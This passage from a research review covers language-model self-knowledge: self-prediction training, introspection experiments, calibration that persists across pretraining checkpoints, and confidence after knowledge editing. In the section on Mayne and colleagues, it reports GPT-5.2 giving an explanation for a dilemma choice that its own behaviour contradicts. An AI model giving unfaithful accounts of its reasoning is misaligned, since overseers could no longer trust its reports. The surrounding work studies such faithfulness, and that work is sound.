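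The developers could measure the new rate and train the original model again, this time on 25%. Let $b(r)$ be the rate at which the model gives in after learning to report $r$, both in percent. The report is true only at a fixed point, where

$$b(r)=r.$$

Suppose $b(r)=15+r/4$. If the model first reports 40, successive rounds produce rates of 25, 21.3 and 20.3, approaching 20, where report and behavior agree. But if $b(r)=85-1.5r$, the same first report leads to rates of 25, 47.5 and 13.75, and the swings keep growing, even though a report of 34 would have been accurate from the start. Repeated training works only if behavior responds weakly enough to what the model learns to report.

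Blandfort and Pawar ran one real round on four models. The behavior to be predicted was a bias toward "yes", measured as how much more often a model endorses something when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". The table gives correlations between predicted and measured bias across 40 categories left out of training.

| Model | Before training | After training, with its new behavior | After training, with its old behavior | Average shift in behavior |
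|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Every model learned to predict itself better. After training, Qwen described its old behavior better than its new behavior, a clear example of the fixed-point problem. Gemma barely changed and nearly reached a fixed point in one round. Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama, which changed most, also partly describes its old behavior, but the published figures, as labeled, indicate the opposite. Llama's behavior may have moved toward what it had learned to report.

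Training can also make a model seem more self-aware by making it behave more like other models. After this training, Llama's self-reports on the bias evaluation improved by 0.22. But predictions of Llama's behavior based only on other models' behavior also improved, by 0.13, so more than half of the gain probably came from this increased similarity.

Other researchers have handled the shift in different ways. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict how Llama behaved after Llama's own self-prediction training, so that GPT-4o's training data was up to date. Zeng and colleagues mostly took their training labels from the model before training, reasoning that small updates preserve most of its behavior.

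### One answer and a general tendency

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's training on four models and checked whether it improved their descriptions of their general tendencies.

| Model | Accuracy in predicting single answers | Correlation of general self-report with behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
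| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Their interpretation is that the two kinds of information exist in different places. The forward pass that produces an answer also contains information about that answer, so fine-tuning only has to connect this information to the model's report. But no single forward pass contains the share of users the model gives in to, because that share results from how the parameters respond to many different conversations. Fine-tuning can teach the model to associate a type of question with a number, but that association will not extend to types that were not in the fine-tuning data.

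This fits Binder's calibration results, because the probabilities of different answers to one prompt are also available in one pass. It may also fit Plunkett's results, even though the models there reported general tendencies, in the form of decision weights that nobody had told them. A weight on ceiling height affects every choice between two condos, so each forward pass that makes such a choice may represent it. How often a model gives in does not affect any particular conversation in this way.

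Blandfort and Pawar suggest showing a model all the items in one conversation, asking it for its overall rate, and comparing that answer with the average of its predictions for each item. If the obstacle is combining predictions across situations, the average should be more accurate, even though both methods give the model the same information.

### Two findings in favor of self-knowledge

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its next one. A model might judge from a patient's profile whether he has heart disease, and explain why. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The benefit is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

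$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. Across 18 models, the share of errors removed ranged from 11% to 37%.

To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better in all five families, by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and up to 4.3 for GPT-5. The advantage is small, since the substitute explanations delivered 88 to 95% of the benefit. It could also come from a resemblance between how a model answers and how it explains. A model that gives a patient's age a lot of weight when it diagnoses will probably also mention age when it explains, even if it has not examined how it reached the diagnosis.

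Some explanations were badly wrong. In 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, every predictor gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation was that it should not actively intervene, but when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models without any special training. In one task, the model had to predict a particular word of its own reply. In another, it had to predict, without writing a chain of thought, what it would decide in an ethical dilemma after writing one. In the remaining tasks, it had to identify which of several paraphrased questions had produced a reply, or recover a secret word from clues written by another copy of itself. On average, models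 did better on tasks about their own behavior than other models did (*p* = 0.021).

These outsiders had never seen a record of the model they were predicting, so the result is weaker evidence of privileged access than Binder's. On the dilemma task, GPT-5.2's prediction was closer to its considered decision than its immediate answer was, but being asked to predict may have made it weigh the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues' own analysis of Qwen3-32B supports this explanation, since the request to predict spread the model's attention more widely over the text.

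The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they set different tasks and gave the outsider different advantages:

| Study | What the model predicts or explains | What the outsider has | Advantage of the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of one short answer | Training on the model's record | 13 to 17 percentage points |
| Naphade and colleagues | Mostly a property of one reply or decision | No record | Significant on average |
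| Mayne and colleagues | Reasons for one answer | The same answer to the same question | 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change its behavior | Training on the model's record | None found |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates across many situations | The same test items | 0.02 in correlation |

The advantage is largest where one forward pass could produce the answer. Predicting the effect of an edit requires comparing two whole replies, and predicting a rate requires combining many. Subject matter may also contribute to the difference. Mayne's questions were mostly about patients, employees and incomes, where there is little reason to expect a model's predictions about itself to be flattering. Many of Blandfort and Pawar's questions were about lying or misuse.

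The distinction between one answer and a general tendency also applies to knowledge boundaries. A model's confidence in a single answer can draw on the forward pass that produces it, but its reliability in a subject such as chemistry is a rate across many questions. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their accuracy by subject from a description alone, the predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with actual accuracy. Showing the models the exact questions raised the correlation to 0.43, but the average accuracy of other models was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.83. A developer who wants to know which subjects a model is weak in would do better to look up other models' scores than to ask the model.

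## Can a model's self-knowledge keep up while the model is still learning?

Benchmark scores and self-assessments describe a model as it was when someone measured it. Further training can give the model an answer it lacked or make it lose one it had, so confidence that was accurate at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) may be wrong at the next.

Average accuracy hides much of this movement. Olmo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, answered 59.5% of 4,960 trivia questions correctly when it was 40% of the way through pretraining, and 65.6% at the end. That net gain of about 300 right answers came from gaining 527 and losing 226.

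These figures come from *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026), which defines persistent calibration as confidence that stays calibrated while the model's knowledge changes, without new graded answers at each checkpoint. Without persistent calibration, a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence is low would keep looking up facts the model has since learned and rely on the model for facts it has since lost.

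### Questions on which two checkpoints differ

An ordinary test of calibration can't show whether confidence has kept up with learning, because successive checkpoints mostly answer the same questions correctly. Wang and colleagues showed this by reusing an old checkpoint's confidence in its own answers as the scores for later checkpoints. Although the copied scores contain no information about the later models, their AUROC on all questions was between 0.80 and 0.85.

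The remedy is a knowledge contrast set, which keeps only the questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another does not. Each question appears twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Confidence based on the question's topic or difficulty is the same both times, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The same is true of the copied numbers.

Choosing questions this way makes calibrated models look miscalibrated. Suppose two checkpoints each have an 80% chance of being right on every question, independently of each other, and both give confidence 0.8. In the contrast set exactly one of the two is right each time, so their accuracy there is 50%. If the checkpoints' confidences are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the corrected confidence for checkpoint 1 is

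$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}.$$

The numerator is the chance that only checkpoint 1 is right, and the denominator is the chance that exactly one checkpoint is right. With confidences of 0.8 and 0.4, the chance that only checkpoint 1 is right is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the chance that only checkpoint 2 is right is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Dividing each by their sum gives corrected confidences of 0.48/0.56 = 0.86 and 0.08/0.56 = 0.14. If both confidences are 0.8, both are corrected to 0.5.

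The formula assumes that the checkpoints succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful when one is a further-trained version of the other. Wang and colleagues argue that this assumption matters less when the two checkpoints have given different answers, and they reached the same conclusions using a correction fitted to the data. They also report a measure that needs no correction, based on how often the right answer has the higher of the two confidences.

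### How well do existing methods keep up?

The experiments used pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B, another open model. The questions came from TriviaQA and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with about 5,000 from each for training and another 5,000 for testing. For the Olmo models, the early checkpoints were at 10, 20 and 30% of pretraining, and the later ones were at 40, 50, 90 and 100%. Marin had three early and three later checkpoints.

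Wang and colleagues compared three ways of estimating confidence. Self-consistency, which needs no training, finds ten likely answers, groups those with the same meaning, and uses the total probability of the top group as the confidence. The other two methods add a small set of parameters, called an adapter, and train it so that the model rates its answer from 0 to 9. One adapter was trained on graded answers from the early checkpoints, and the other on graded answers from the later checkpoints on which it would be tested. The table gives AUROC on the contrast sets, along with the result of always favoring the later checkpoint.

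| Model and questions | Always favor the later checkpoint | Self-consistency | Adapter from early checkpoints | Adapter from later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.633 | 0.741 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.840 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.735 | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.825 |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.712 | 0.808 | 0.688 | 0.827 |
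| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.653 | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.840 |

On all the Jeopardy questions, self-consistency on Marin 8B nearly matched the adapter from later checkpoints (0.886 against 0.890), but it scored lower on the contrast set (0.760 against 0.825). Recalibrating the self-consistency values on the early checkpoints did not close such gaps. For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, recalibration cut ECE on all questions from 0.069 to below 0.02 but left the contrast-set AUROC at 0.73.

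The contrast-set figures also make every method look better than it is, because models usually improve during pretraining. Always picking the later checkpoint, regardless of the question, can score 0.78. Wang and colleagues also report a balanced comparison that gives equal weight to answers gained and answers lost, so that this rule does no better than chance. For Marin 8B on Jeopardy, the right answer had the higher confidence in 67% of pairs with self-consistency, 70% with the adapter from early checkpoints and 73% with the adapter from later checkpoints, which had up-to-date grades.

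A contrast set rules out judgments based on the question alone, but a judge who knows the fact can still pick the right answer, since the two checkpoints answered differently. To test for this, Wang and colleagues had an old checkpoint judge the later checkpoints' answers. By AUROC, self-consistency on the later checkpoints beat the old checkpoint in five of six cases, and the adapter from early checkpoints beat it in three. On the balanced comparison, self-consistency won in only four cases and the adapter in two, according to the published figures.

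For Marin 8B on Jeopardy, the old checkpoint with its adapter had an AUROC of 0.843, higher than any method in the table. Wang and colleagues suggest that the old checkpoint works like a third vote. Wrong answers tend to differ between checkpoints, so a checkpoint that answered incorrectly may still rate the right answer as more plausible than another checkpoint's error. The results are therefore moderate evidence that self-consistency follows a model's changing knowledge, and weak evidence that a trained adapter does.

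### Moving confidence from one checkpoint to another

An adapter trained on one checkpoint may rely on features specific to that checkpoint. Training it on several should reduce this reliance. For Marin 8B, doing so raised the contrast-set AUROC from 0.562 to 0.759 on Jeopardy and from 0.642 to 0.806 on TriviaQA. Part of the gain may come from the adapter generally assigning higher confidence to later checkpoints. On the balanced comparison, the result improved from 62% to 70% on Jeopardy but stayed at 61% on TriviaQA. For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, using several early checkpoints did not change the AUROC.

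Confidence adapters transfer much better to later checkpoints than to earlier ones. An adapter trained on Olmo 3 7B at 10% of pretraining had an AUROC of 0.870 on the finished model, close to the 0.885 of an adapter trained on the finished model itself. The finished model's adapter had an AUROC of only 0.671 on the 10% checkpoint, compared with 0.860 for the adapter trained on that checkpoint. These figures cover all the TriviaQA test questions, not just a contrast set.

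Wang and colleagues suggest that features which form early in pretraining tend to last, so an adapter that relies on them still works later. An adapter trained at the end can rely on features that did not exist earlier, so it may fail on earlier checkpoints. To support this explanation, they trained ten adapters with different random seeds at each checkpoint and found that the resulting internal states varied more at later checkpoints, as if more features were available. This asymmetry helps developers, who need confidence estimates to keep working as training continues.

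But an adapter that is excellent at one checkpoint can be useless at the next. In another experiment, one adapter trained on two checkpoints at once, with real grades for the earlier checkpoint and grades set by coin flip for the later one. Its AUROC generally collapsed on the later checkpoint but did not suffer on the earlier one. The experiment shows that such adapters exist, but not how often ordinary training would produce one.

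Fresh grades also help only on similar questions. When Wang and colleagues tested the TriviaQA adapters for Olmo 3 7B on biomedical questions, the adapter from later checkpoints had a contrast-set AUROC of 0.691, compared with 0.680 for the one from early checkpoints.

### Can a fixed outside judge keep up?

A developer could replace the model's own confidence with an outside judge, such as the generalized correctness model that Xiao and colleagues trained on many models' graded answers. Wang and colleagues tested this judge, which is based on Qwen3-8B, on the same contrast sets. It roughly matched the adapter from later checkpoints on Olmo 3 7B, but its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.14 lower on Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B.

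Their explanation is that the judge, Qwen3-8B, checks answers against its own knowledge. That knowledge includes many of the facts that separate two checkpoints of a weaker model, but fewer of those that separate two checkpoints of a stronger one. As a model keeps learning, a fixed judge will be able to check a shrinking share of what the model has learned.

Another cause of the gap is that the judge receives only the question and the answer, not which checkpoint wrote it, so it can't score the later checkpoint's answers higher on that basis. On the balanced comparison, the judge beat self-consistency in five of the six cases and the adapter from early checkpoints in four. A fixed judge of this size therefore falls behind fresh training on stronger models, but not clearly behind the methods developers could use without fresh grades.

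### Explanations that follow a changing model

Self-prediction training has a related difficulty, called the fixed-point problem, in which learning to describe a behavior can change the behavior. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that a model's descriptions can change along with the behavior, even when the training labels stay fixed.

In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A". The researchers then trained it to report whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. The labels always described the original model. To limit changes in the model's ordinary answers, they added a penalty to the training loss:

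$$\text{loss}=\text{explanation loss}+\lambda\,\text{KL}(\text{original answers}\,\|\,\text{current answers}).$$

The KL term measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The model's behavior drifted despite the penalty. For example, suppose the original model chooses A with the hint and B without it, so that the label is "would change to B". If the trained model now chooses B either way, the label is wrong for it, because removing the hint would no longer change its answer.

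When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the trained model favored the explanation that fit its current behavior 79% of the time. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. The rate was 82% when the model judged people's conduct in Reddit posts under different framings, and 63% when it predicted how a user's stated role would affect whether it refused a request.

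Guo and colleagues also trained an outsider, a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B, on correct labels for the changed model. They report that the outsider's explanations of the changed model were right 78.5% of the time, while the changed model's explanations of itself were right about 88% of the time. Both started from the same model, so differences in pretraining can't explain this gap, though they might explain the one in Binder and colleagues' experiment. This result is some of the better evidence for privileged access.

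The report probably reuses the computation that produces the answer. When the researchers swapped internal activations between prompts, the effects on the answer and on the explanation correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. Such reuse, like Binder's self-simulation, would not be second-order computation.

Coupling failed without the penalty. Behavior drifted further, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. A small penalty weight of about 0.005 was enough to reverse this. Coupling also failed when the researchers trained only a small adapter instead of the whole model. It needs varied behavior too, because a model that refuses nearly every harmful request, whatever the user's role, can learn to say "no change" every time.

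Guo and colleagues propose that coupling depends on how often the labels agree with the model's current behavior. They tested this by regenerating the labels at every step and making a fixed share of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were correct, but at 60% or below the explanations became inaccurate altogether.

That threshold does not hold in general. The researchers also trained Qwen on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behavior, which matched Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still fit its own current behavior best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The experiment with wrong labels used a higher learning rate because wrong labels did little harm at the usual rate. Higher learning rates also made behavior drift further from the labels while strengthening the coupling, which the researchers list as evidence against their hypothesis.

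The coupling between the model's explanations and its behavior extended to newly learned behavior. The researchers added invented questions to the training, such as which label a fictitious system assigns to a "sorvian crystal", and gave answers but no explanations. The model then correctly explained how hints affected its answers 90.5% of the time on these questions and 79.8% of the time on new invented ones. A version without this extra training explained the new model's behavior only at chance.

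Confidence might not benefit in the same way, because a model can compute what it would answer without a hint but not whether that answer is true.

### Accurate self-reports can arrive late

A model's descriptions of itself can lag far behind its behavior, even when it learns to give them without being trained to. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) returned to Plunkett's experiment, in which a model learns to choose on behalf of invented characters with random preferences. They trained Qwen3-32B only on the choices of 100 characters and tested its self-reports throughout training.

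| Checkpoint | Correlation of choices with intended preferences | Correlation of self-reports with actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the model already chose well but described the preferences behind its choices poorly. Atkinson and colleagues removed the learned parameters layer by layer to see what had changed by the later checkpoint. They found that the information about preferences had moved five or six layers closer to the start of the network.

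They tested whether this location matters by training only some layers of Qwen3-14B, which did not learn to report its preferences when they trained all 40. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate, while training only later layers did not. One explanation is that the model has to store a preference early enough for later layers to put it into words.

This suggests a way to check self-reports without reading them. The researchers built 32 pairs of models. The models in each pair chose equally well, but only one reported accurately. In each model, the researchers measured how much each learned component contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. The groups overlapped, so the measure can't confirm that any particular model's reports are accurate.

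The late jump may not be typical. Among five sizes of Qwen3, only the largest showed signs of recovering accurate reports. Atkinson and colleagues had also selected the main run from 15 configurations partly because its reports were accurate. In Gemma 4 31B, accurate reports either developed together with good choices or did not develop. When the researchers tested the same Qwen3-32B checkpoints with reasoning switched on, the reports stayed fairly accurate throughout.

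### Confidence after knowledge editing

Developers can also change individual facts in a finished model without retraining it on a large dataset. Knowledge editing does this by adjusting some of the model's parameters so that it gives a new answer. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) found that these edits raise accuracy more than confidence, which leaves the model underconfident in its new answers.

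Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, looked at facts that nobody had edited. After 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, he tested it on 174 other facts that the original model had reliably known. Each test included a document that either agreed with the model's remembered answer or asserted another, and Anand computed

$$M=\log P(\text{alternative answer})-\log P(\text{remembered answer}).$$

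A value far from zero means the model strongly favors one answer. If its confidence is useful, the model should be right more often when the value is far from zero.

One editing method left accuracy on MMLU unchanged at 62.75%, but made the model much worse at ranking its decisions by confidence. For every possible confidence cutoff, Anand discarded the decisions below it and calculated the error rate of the rest. The average of these error rates rose by 0.107 after the edit, compared with 0.005 after random parameter changes of matched size. He also reports that the error rate among the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

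This model was more damaged than its unchanged MMLU score suggests. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had tripled from 9.8 to 29.0. Random damage that raised perplexity to 26 increased the average error by 0.088, close to the 0.107 increase from editing. A second editing method, MEMIT, gives clearer evidence that editing does specific harm. It raised perplexity only to 11.5 and lowered the MMLU score by two points, yet the average error rose by 0.102. On a Mistral model, the size of the effect varied threefold with the order of the edits.

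### Choosing what to practice

An agent can also use an up-to-date estimate of its own ability to decide what to practice. Practicing goals it has already mastered or can't achieve wastes time, so a natural choice is to practice the goals on which it is improving.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, built this into a small language-model agent that plays a text game. In the game, the agent picks up objects, grows plants with water and feeds the plants or other animals to animals. The training set had 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible with the objects provided. A separate adapter on the same initial language model learned to predict from the description of a goal whether the agent would achieve it, using the results of its latest attempts. If $C_t(g)$ is the predicted chance of achieving goal $g$ at time $t$, then the estimated learning progress is

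$$\left|C_t(g)-C_{t-N}(g)\right|,$$

where $N$ is the number of updates to the estimator since the older estimate. A goal whose estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 scores 0.3, while one that stays at 0 or at 0.95 scores 0. A falling estimate also counts, so the agent returns to goals it is forgetting. It chose goals in proportion to these scores, with some random choices so that it would keep exploring.

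Among the methods that did not rely on experts to group the goals, only MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category. On goals left out of training, its estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that kept a separate record for each goal and so had no data on new ones. MAGELLAN's error was still 0.30 on the hardest goals, which involved raising carnivores.

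The estimator stayed current because the game graded every attempt. It did poorly when Gaven and colleagues froze the underlying language model and trained only the final part of the estimator. MAGELLAN is a good example of confidence that keeps up through constant supervision, but not of calibration that persists without it. An outsider with the same record of attempts might have made equally good predictions, since the estimator saw only the goals and results.

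### Which remedies keep up?

Renewing the labels from the current model is the most dependable option on familiar questions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it gave the highest contrast-set AUROC of the three methods in every row of the table. If there is an answer key, the developer only has to rerun the model, grade the answers and retrain a small adapter. The developer may have no way to renew the labels for questions without an answer key, such as open research questions.

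Training a model's confidence alongside the task updates that confidence automatically as the model learns. RLCR, for example, uses the grade for each new answer to correct the confidence stated with it. The updating stops when the training does. Damani and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show whether the confidence would stay accurate through a later round of training that rewards only right answers. The experiments on introspective coupling suggest that adding a fixed set of self-report examples to such a round might help, but those examples concerned the model's behavior, not whether its answers were true.

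Self-consistency estimates confidence from how much the current model's answers agree, so it needs no graded answers and no updating as the model learns. But agreement can reflect a newly learned error as readily as new knowledge. If further training includes many web pages that give the same wrong birthday for someone, the model's answers will converge on that date and its confidence will rise.
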